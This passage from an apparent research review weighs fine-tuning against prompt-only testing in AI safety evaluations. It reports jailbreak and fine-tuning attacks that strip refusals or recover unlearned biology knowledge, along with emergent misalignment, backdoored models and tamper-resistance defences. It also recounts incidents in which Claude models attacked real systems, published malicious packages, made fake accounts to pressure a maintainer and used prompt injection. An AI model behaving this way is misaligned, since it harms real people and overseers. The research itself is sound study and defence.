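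The NCSC's account supports part of the case that fine-tuning is the likelier route to harmful behaviour. Some attackers already use open models, so they have the access needed to fine-tune them, and those who buy from resellers are willing to break the law to get around a company's controls. But in Martin's report, the NCSC does not mention fine-tuning. It attributes the attackers' gains to speed, persistence and low cost, and says that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Attackers who can exploit known weaknesses with a cheap model and ready-made software have little reason to train the model further.

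The account also does not show that these attackers left their models unmodified. The NCSC was describing incidents that organisations had reported, and a victim's records show what an attacker did to the network but not how the attacker's model was made. The NCSC also noted that the current tools are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attackers may be missing from its account.

### Why the record is biased

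Companies can monitor their own services but not the models that people download. Users with an ordinary Claude account cannot change the model's weights, so Anthropic's study of banned accounts could not have found fine-tuning, however common it was elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being monitored. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that people run open models on their own machines, so nobody fully knows how they use them.

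Investigators who arrive after an attack have similar difficulty proving that the attackers used AI. In *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company Sophos describes a case where it could prove this because the attackers left their development software on a device its staff could examine. Sophos usually finds no such trace, and it thinks AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security firm can demonstrate.

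Goldstein and Sastry call this a selection effect: if the cases that go undetected differ systematically from those that investigators find, conclusions drawn from the known cases will be biased. A simple calculation shows how large the bias could be. Let $\pi$ be the true share of attackers who fine-tune, and let $d_f$ and $d_p$ be the chances of detecting an attacker who fine-tunes and one who only prompts. The share of fine-tuners among the known cases is then

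$$\frac{\pi d_f}{\pi d_f + (1-\pi)\, d_p}.$$

As an invented example, if companies caught 20% of attackers who prompt hosted models and investigators identified 1% of those who fine-tune their own, fine-tuners would make up less than 5% of known cases even if they were half of all attackers. If nine attackers in ten fine-tuned, they would still make up only 31%. Doubling both detection rates would double the number of known cases without changing these percentages. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so no simple adjustment can correct the record of misuse.

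Public collections of models are biased in another way. Hugging Face and Civitai contain what people are willing to publish, including a great deal of hobbyist work and sexual fiction. Someone who trained a model for a serious crime would have good reason to keep it private. The number of public uncensored models therefore overstates the number of criminals who modify models, and it may leave out the most dangerous models.

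For catastrophic misuse, the number of past cases is a poor guide to the risk, even if investigators detect every one. An attack that happens on average once in 20 years has about an 82% chance of not occurring in any four-year period. Four years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the danger was small, and no evidence about whether the eventual attacker would prompt or fine-tune. Past behaviour may also stop being a guide when the technology changes. Goldstein and Sastry point out that people who ignored earlier AI systems may adopt a later one that suits their purpose better.

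### Which actors and which harms

The prediction holds best for people who make sexual images of real individuals. They fine-tune in large numbers, and they don't need to be experts. Photographs of the victim are easy to collect, and the abuser can see at once whether the training has worked. An evaluation of an open image model that left out fine-tuning would miss one of the main ways people abuse such models.

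Ordinary cybercriminals appear to use whatever is cheap and convenient, whether a hosted model, resold access or a downloaded model with its refusals already removed. The most realistic test of the threat they pose gives a model without refusals the kinds of prompts and attack software they use. Training the model to hack better is a reasonable precaution, since some developers already try to do this, but there is little public evidence that many criminals do so or that they gain much from it.

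Professional teams and states are the least documented groups. They have the means to fine-tune a model well and the strongest reasons to hide it. Martin mentions an FBI warning that state-sponsored groups, as well as criminals, were using Artex, the attack software most prominent in the NCSC's account. The warning doesn't show what these users had done to the models behind Artex. Evaluators therefore have to reason from the resources of professional teams and states rather than from the few known cases.

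The evidence from deepfakes does not transfer easily to biological weapons and other catastrophic harms. Good training material is much harder to find for dangerous biology than for a person's face, and checking the results may require a laboratory. Fine-tuning could therefore be rarer among would-be bioterrorists than among makers of deepfakes, but a single success would matter far more. Developers cannot wait to observe such misuse without allowing the harm to happen, so they have to rely on tests of plausibility and performance that they can run before release.

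## Misaligned models as the adversary

The attackers described so far are people, but critics of prompt-only tests also worry about misaligned AI systems. They often conflate two claims. The first is that an AI system with access to an API, a set of weights or a training job would itself fine-tune another model or its own successor. The second is that models become misaligned through training, so a well-behaved model told to act misaligned is a poor substitute for a misaligned one, and evaluators would learn more from a model fine-tuned to be misaligned. Either claim could be true without the other, and they require different tests.

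### AI systems that fine-tune other models

In the threat model for their attacks on commercial services, Murphy and colleagues wrote that future adversaries could include a misaligned AI of limited ability that can act on its own. They wrote that it might subvert a much more powerful model that is aligned but open to fine-tuning. The weaker system could submit a training job that removed the stronger model's refusals, then give the resulting model instructions, without having to outwit the stronger model in conversation. People carried out all the attacks in the study, so it does not show that an AI system would do this.

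One reason to expect a misaligned model to use fine-tuning is that changes to weights last. An AI agent's influence normally ends with its task, but a change it makes to a model's weights carries over into every later conversation and every copy of that model. Such a change can also be hard to notice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning can produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word.

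AI systems also have more opportunities now that researchers use models to build and test other models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used Claude Opus 5 to run simulated tests of eight models. In a similar investigation, Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify results and could not check every classification by hand. A model that graded answers during reinforcement learning would have even more influence, and it would not need an account, money or stolen weights.

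An AI system working from outside a developer would face larger obstacles. It would have enough time, since the commercial fine-tuning jobs that Murphy and colleagues ran took 1.5 to 4 hours, and the test runs in which Claude models attacked real systems, described below, involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Money and an identity would be harder to get. In one of those runs, Claude Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to open an account on a public software site. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that the site had not blocked. A paid fine-tuning service would be harder to get into, though a model that already works inside a developer's systems could use computing power that the developer pays for.

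Training jobs also leave traces, including the data, the logs and the altered weights, which someone must then deploy. But people have to look for these traces. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in from January 2026, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, so this check depended partly on a model. People also have to recognise what they find. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

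The new model also might not share the old one's aims, although some traits do pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned a model to be misaligned, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained another model on them. The second model could become misaligned too, even when the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. However, it acquired a general tendency to misbehave. An AI system trying to preserve a particular goal would need much more precise control, because a broadly malicious successor might obstruct that goal as readily as any other.

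This doubt applies to an AI system trying to create a successor, but much less to one trying to obtain a tool. In the scenario that Murphy and colleagues describe, the powerful model only has to follow the weaker model's instructions, not share its goals. A model that doesn't refuse requests will follow anyone's instructions.

During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to make other people's AI coding assistants take unintended actions. It used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that another model will read, and this required no access to training. Like cybercriminals who rely on ready-made tools, an AI agent may have little reason to fine-tune when an easier method is available.

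Evaluators who suspect that an AI system would fine-tune other models would need an agent test, in which the system works through a long task with tools. They would not necessarily have to fine-tune the system itself. The test could give the system access to a simulated training job and show whether it tampers with the data or the scoring. Fine-tuning matters when evaluators assess the model that might be the target. For that assessment, it matters little whether a person or an AI system submits the fine-tuning job, provided the red team is at least as good at fine-tuning as either of them. This extends Clymer's condition for human-bounding elicitation to an adversary that is not human.

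### Narrow training, broad misalignment

Much of the support for the claim about stand-ins comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. As expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. In some answers it asserted that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave users violent or illegal advice they had not asked for. The rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

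The researchers also trained three kinds of comparison model. One learned from secure code, and another learned to comply with harmful requests. The third learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None became misaligned in a similar way. Because the third model learned from the same code, Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the answers seem to imply matters as well as their content.

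The comparison also shows that emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals discussed in earlier sections. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while those trained to comply with such requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour. A helpful-only model is therefore not a misaligned one. Testing it shows what a malicious user could get from it, but not how it would behave if it were misaligned. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, reports refusals separately and compares each harmful training set with a matching harmless one.

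Later work found the effect less general than the original numbers suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They noted that the original 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for the models to complete, and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. They then measured

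$$\Delta = \bar{a}_{\text{secure}} - \bar{a}_{\text{insecure}},$$

the difference between the average score of a model trained on secure code and that of the same model trained on insecure code. Subtracting in this way removes the damage that any fine-tuning might do to a model's behaviour.

Each of the 12 open models was trained twice, with different random starting conditions. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed a statistically significant difference both times. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.06 points lower in one run and 4.42 points lower in the other. Larger models tended to show a larger effect, so the low overall rate is less reassuring for developers of the biggest models.

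Misalignment also appeared late in training, after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. Stopping early can therefore help a company that wants to fine-tune a model for legitimate work, but it does not protect against someone who wants a misaligned model, because they can keep training.

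### Trained villains and prompted ones

Evaluators can make a model stand in for a misaligned one without changing its weights, by telling it to be evil or filling its prompt with examples of bad behaviour. Fine-tuning is worth the extra work only if it produces different behaviour from these methods.

Putting examples of insecure code in the prompt, a form of in-context learning, does not appear to cause broad misbehaviour. A referee for the study by Betley and colleagues noted this in the journal's *Peer Review File*. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a later experiment by Afonin and colleagues that also found no effect from insecure code. In that experiment, however, examples of bad medical or security advice produced misaligned behaviour at rates of 2% to 17%, so prompting can produce some emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice has produced rates of up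 to 40%, according to Betley and colleagues, though in different experiments.

Telling a model to be evil is more effective but produces a different pattern of behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activations to measure how closely each of 822 ordinary user prompts resembled the harmful training data. The less a prompt resembled the data, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such trend.

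A model prompted to play a villain can therefore mislead an evaluator about which requests lead to harmful behaviour. Suppose training has made a model misaligned mainly when people ask for advice. A model role-playing that misalignment might misbehave just as much when writing code, so a test that asked only for code would appear to work but could miss the problem in the trained model.

Findings from one model fine-tuned to be misaligned can also fail to apply to another, so a detector that works on the first may not work on the second. Li and colleagues compared the patterns of internal activity associated with misalignment in versions of the same model fine-tuned on different data. The patterns from bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the patterns point in the same direction. Those from bad medical advice and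 insecure code were essentially unrelated, at −0.04. When the researchers tried to suppress misalignment in the medical model by removing the insecure-code pattern, the model became more misaligned.

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning changes in these models. One explanation is that it strengthens a villainous persona the model had already learned. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches entirely to such a persona, because the misbehaviour depends so much on the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the question open.

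Fine-tuned stand-ins are already useful for checking whether a test works at all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) fine-tuned four models on three sets of harmful advice and then ran its own misalignment tests on them. The models scored highly for misalignment, so the tests could at least detect an obvious case. The models' answers were extreme, however, so this result doesn't show that the tests would catch a subtle case.

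These models also differ from the misaligned AI that worries evaluators most. A system with a goal of its own would presumably choose when to misbehave and might sandbag on a test. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" behaviour. It can also be easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Fine-tuned models are more realistic than role-play as stand-ins for a model with misalignment that spread from bad training data, but not as stand-ins for a model that plans.

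### Attacks by models that nobody had fine-tuned to misbehave

In 2026, Claude models attacked real computer systems, though no one had fine-tuned them to do so. Anthropic described four such incidents in September. Each occurred during a cybersecurity exercise in which the model had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

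In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the site from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One of the machines leaked its access credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

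AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests that July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately left internet access on and disabled some safety filters, as was its practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

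Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. To test how far the evidence justified this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the PyPI incident in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing its task.

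Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident with simulated tools and no internet connection. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

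A test with only questions could therefore have given a reassuring result for a model that later attacked. The agent test revealed the danger without any change to the weights.

To see how widespread the behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and why it stopped when it did not get that far:

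| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
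| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if it were more capable or the attack were easier. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because the model correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

These incidents weaken the idea that serious misbehaviour would come mainly through fine-tuning. The models misbehaved when given only a difficult task, tools and an open connection. They also did not behave like the misaligned models that researchers have built as stand-ins. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 pursued an assigned exercise recklessly, whereas a model trained on insecure code gives malicious advice in response to harmless questions. Studying such a model would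 have given evaluators little warning of what Mythos 5 did.

The developer's own training may still have contributed to the misalignment, although nobody had set out to produce it. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples had occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, and adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour on a separate test.

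Ordinary tests had not given enough warning either. Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, yet in the AISI scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. (Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its rate might have been higher in longer tests.) Anthropic says it had never tried a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. It has since added one. The earlier tests fell short because of the scenarios chosen, and fine-tuning the model would not have fixed that.

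Better scenarios may not be enough for newer models. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of the AISI runs, but the later Claude models raised it much more often. These later models may attack less because they are better aligned or because they recognise the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which.

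## How much more fine-tuning gets out of a model than prompting

In laboratory tests, the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting ranges from almost nothing to most of what a model knows about a subject, depending on what the training has to achieve. Training may remove refusals, so that a model answers harmful requests with the knowledge it already shows on harmless ones. It may recover knowledge that the developer tried to suppress. It may also add skill, so that the model does better at a dangerous task than it did before training, even when it didn't refuse. Researchers have measured all three effects, but mostly in separate experiments with different models and tests, so the results don't give a single figure.

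### Removing refusals

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples could undo GPT-3.5's refusal training, as Che and colleagues recount. Companies have since added screening to their fine-tuning services, so that result is a poor guide to newer models.

Murphy and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on more recent models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the models 60 harmful requests under ten combinations of training and prompting. An AI grader scored each response from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible), based on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. Jailbreak prompts alone generally had a limited effect. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The most effective attacks combined training with jailbreak prompts, and the best of these consistently scored close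 to 1.

The jailbreaks that worked best as prompts also tended to work best in the combined attacks, although Murphy and colleagues had few cases to compare. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model therefore still needs good prompts.

The training usually did little damage to general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, three of four OpenAI models scored about as well after the combined attacks as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse after any kind of fine-tuning. But the grader of the harmful answers gave higher scores for detail and confidence, so a high-scoring answer could still be wrong.

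To check correctness, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and then tried eight attacks. Every jailbreak got the models to answer mathematics questions again, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. The loss varied greatly between attacks. According to Zhu and colleagues, it was close to zero for both fine-tuning and a kind of jailbreak that fills the prompt with examples. Fine-tuning therefore clearly outperformed poor jailbreaks but had very little advantage over the best ones.

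Stronger models have narrowed the difference further. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 with jailbreaks, at maximum thinking effort, outscored the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 without them on all five of their multiple-choice biology benchmarks. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, however, jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. The researchers used a helpful-only version that didn't need a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks themselves caused the loss. An attacker who can remove refusals from the weights avoids that loss. This supports the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning keeps an advantage on long projects, though one preliminary trial is weak evidence.

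*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides software that measures the effect directly in open models by testing the same model with and without its safeguards.

### Imitation and reinforcement

The kind of training matters too. Most studies of harmful fine-tuning have used SFT. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with RL on three open models, using the same harmful requests and similar amounts of compute. SFT trained the models on answers from an existing dataset, while in RL a second model scored how harmful each answer the model gave was.

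The table shows each model's RL result beside the best of three SFT runs, judged by score on questions about hazardous knowledge.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Maths problems solved | Hazardous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 9% | 81% | 16% |
| | SFT | 65% | 36% | 42% |
| | RL | 73% | 79% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| | SFT | 66% | 33% | 52% |
| | RL | 79% | 89% | 65% |
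| Ministral-8B | None | 20% | 73% | 15% |
| | SFT | 69% | 74% | 30% |
| | RL | 84% | 75% | 50% |

RL made the models more likely to help and barely lowered their maths scores, whereas these SFT runs cut the two Qwen models' scores by more than half. Gentler SFT lowered maths scores less but also removed fewer refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gentlest run kept the maths score at 88% but produced unsafe answers only 30% of the time.

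Much of the rise in the last column probably comes from models using what they already knew, rather than from hazardous facts learned during RL. Feng and colleagues had rewritten the questions to make a malicious purpose explicit, and the untrained models probably scored so low because they refused. The comparison left out jailbreak prompts, so it does not measure the advantage of fine-tuning over prompting. It does imply that an evaluator who tries only SFT may underestimate what fine-tuning can do, at least with models of this size. OpenAI included RL when it attacked its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

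### Recovering suppressed knowledge

Fine-tuning has its largest measured advantage over prompting on models that have been through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge of one subject and leave the rest in place. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They saved the model at eight stages of each method and added one model from another team, for a total of 65. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, three of which were forms of fine-tuning.

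The test offered four choices per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 70%. The unlearning method that best combined forgetting with preserving general ability lowered the score to 26%. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Prompting thus recovered about 5% of the lost score and tampering about 91%, so someone who had only prompted this model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

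All eight unlearning methods had this problem. For the best model from each method, the strongest prompt attack reached a score between 27% and 39%, and the strongest tampering attack reached between 36% and 71%. Che and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 16 training steps, each a single adjustment of the weights, and for six of the eight methods one step was enough to raise the score by more than 25 percentage points.

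They also wanted to know whether tampering could help evaluators anticipate jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, which would be valuable even for a closed model that outsiders can only prompt. Tampering could predict which models will be vulnerable to new prompts. It could also give evaluators a cautious estimate of the worst case, if it reliably gets at least as much out of a model as prompts do.

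Different attacks served these two purposes. The success of prompt attacks correlated with that of attacks on the model's activations, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave the cautious estimate. The better of two such attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a prompt attack that it had kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65.

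Those five exceptions show that a round of fine-tuning does not guarantee an upper bound, because evaluators try only a few of the possible changes to the weights. The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because all 65 models came from the same original model and most were successive stages of the same eight training runs. When Che and colleagues repeated the work with nine models and harmful requests instead of biology questions, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation.

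### Adding skill

To measure added skill separately, researchers have to begin with a model that no longer refuses. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, they started from open models whose refusals someone had already removed and trained them on a closed model's harmless-looking answers. They then tested the models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They reported the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model that the training closes:

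$$\text{PGR} = \frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

Here $m$ is the score on the test, $W$ is the weak model before fine-tuning, $F$ is the same model after fine-tuning, and $S$ is the strong model. Suppose the weak model scores 30, the strong model 80 and the fine-tuned model 50. Fine-tuning has closed 20 points of the 50-point gap, so the PGR is 40%. A PGR of 100% means that the fine-tuned model matches the strong one, and a negative PGR means that fine-tuning lowered the weak model's score.

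Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap between itself and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers controlled the length of the answers, since graders tend to favour long ones. Training the weak models on their own answers and on chemistry textbooks produced little gain or a loss. Material in a similar style from less closely related subjects also helped much less, so the model had not merely learned to sound like Claude.

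PGR is a relative measure, so it can make a trivial gain look large. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong one 62, a gain of one point gives a PGR of 50%. A high PGR also doesn't mean that a model is dangerous, because the strong model may fall well short of what a real attempt would require.

The result also depends heavily on the grading method. The 38.8% figure comes from an AI grader that compared the main parts of each answer with reference answers. An older method, which counted how many expected technical terms an answer contained, gave a PGR of 61.5%. To compare the two methods, the researchers asked chemical-weapons experts to judge 120 pairs of answers. The AI grader's choices matched the experts' preferences 88% of the time. The keyword method's matched 75% of the time, only slightly better than the 72% that would have come from always choosing the longer answer.

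The researchers also planted realistic mistakes in good answers. The comparison method marked answers down for 50.9% of the mistakes, and the keyword method for 10.5%. Even the better method missed about half, in a field where one wrong detail can ruin a procedure. Both methods may therefore score a fine-tuned model's instructions too highly if it writes like an expert.

### The cost of an attack

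Computing power does not seem to be much of an obstacle in any of these comparisons. Murphy and colleagues' open-weight training jobs took an average of 15 minutes on data-centre chips. Feng and colleagues needed less than an hour on two chips for each model, whether they used SFT or RL. For someone who has the weights, fine-tuning can even take less computation than prompting. Che and colleagues counted how many times each attack ran data through the model and found tampering more efficient than the best automated searches for prompts.

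These figures leave out the work of collecting training material, and the best open-weight models of 2026 are much larger and cost more to train and run.

### A model that changes after the test

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test, however skilled the tester, can certify how a model will behave after its weights change. Black-box tests, which include prompt tests, examine only a model's inputs and outputs. The result holds even if testers can ask unlimited questions and the change is a single training step on harmless data.

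The proof uses the fact that models with different weights can behave identically. For example, suppose a toy model multiplies its input $x$ by two weights in turn, so that $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Model A has $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, and model B has $w_1 = 10$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. Both return their input unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

Now train each model for one step on the same example, with input 1 and desired output 2. Under a standard training rule (half the squared error, with a step size of 0.1), each weight increases by a tenth of the other weight. The outputs for an input of 1 become

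$$\text{A: } 1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21, \qquad \text{B: } 10.01 \times 1.1 \approx 11.01.$$

Model A has moved a little towards the desired answer, and model B has moved far past it. Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices of weights. They show that, under mild conditions, someone can choose the weights so that the updated model gives any given forbidden answer.

They then built language models with this flaw. A sabotaged version of Llama 3.2 3B responded safely to 95% of the harmful requests in one benchmark. After a single update on ordinary instructions, that fell to 9%, while an unsabotaged version stayed at 97%.

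The proof shows that prompt tests cannot rule out such a model. It does not show that such a model is likely, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that the flaw commonly arises in normal training. The result is therefore most worrying for people who build on a model from a developer they have no reason to trust. It also concerns how a model behaves rather than its maximum capability. A single fine-tuning test can miss the flaw, because the outcome depends on the training data. The sabotaged Llama still responded safely to 92% of the requests after an update on maths problems instead of ordinary instructions.

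### Training models to resist tampering

If developers could make weights hard to retrain, fine-tuning would lose much of its advantage. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and presented it as the first to prove robust under rigorous attack. In tests by Che and colleagues, TAR resisted fine-tuning better than any other method, and only one of nine attacks raised the hazardous-biology score by more than 10 points. But the model's conversation score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and it often struggled to write fluently. This loss of general ability made the model hard to misuse, but also left it of little use to developers.

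Defences against fine-tuning have often looked better in their developers' own tests than in anyone else's. Bakman and colleagues summarise *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) as showing that attackers who adapted their methods to a defence could get around it. Like a low prompted score, a durability test is misleading because it reports the most damage done by the attacks that the testers tried, and a slightly different attack may do more. According to *TamperBench*, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best results from outside testers are only several hundred.

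TamperBench therefore searched for strong attacks instead of fixing one in advance, which can understate the danger. It ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 settings for each pairing. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without this condition, the search can exaggerate the danger by selecting a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. One attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, cut its general score from 59% to 18%.

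Even with this condition, the most harmful attack on each model reached a harm score above 0.74, on the same scale from 0 to 1 that Murphy and colleagues used. The researchers then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Some defences helped against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one called Booster lowered the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, all the tuned models scored 0.82 or higher. Such a defence might stop a casual attempt or an accident but would not stop a determined attacker. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

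Concentrating on fine-tuning can also leave easier routes open. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that well-known methods involving no fine-tuning raised attack success rates on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

Feng and colleagues have proposed a defence aimed specifically at RL. RL works by comparing a model's different attempts, so they trained models to vary their responses to harmful requests as little as possible. They proved that the learning signal shrinks along with this variety:

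$$\lVert \nabla J \rVert \le C\sqrt{\bar{H}}$$

The left side is the size of the push that RL gives to the weights, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar{H}$ is the average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. When the entropy is close to zero, RL can barely change the weights. In the developers' experiments, the defence reduced harmful scores after RL by an average of 52.4%, compared with 6.4% for earlier defences. They also tried attacks designed to defeat it. But this is again a team testing its own defence, and the record of earlier methods is a reason to wait for outsiders to try to break it.

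### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Filtering pre-training data has held up better, because it leaves an attacker with less to recover. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to hazardous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

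Researchers compared the filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject. The two safeguards performed about equally well in prompt tests, but fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking and did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards could withstand.

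This is one of the best laboratory arguments for including fine-tuning in an evaluation. A model that never learned a subject and a model trained only to suppress it can give the same answers to prompts. The first might be safe to release, but anyone willing to train the second briefly could recover the suppressed knowledge.

The attack was still small compared with what a serious adversary could do. It took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. A professional team could spend thousands of times as much and might choose its training material more carefully. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accepts that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently laborious.

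O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The models were small and not competitive with the best of their size, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

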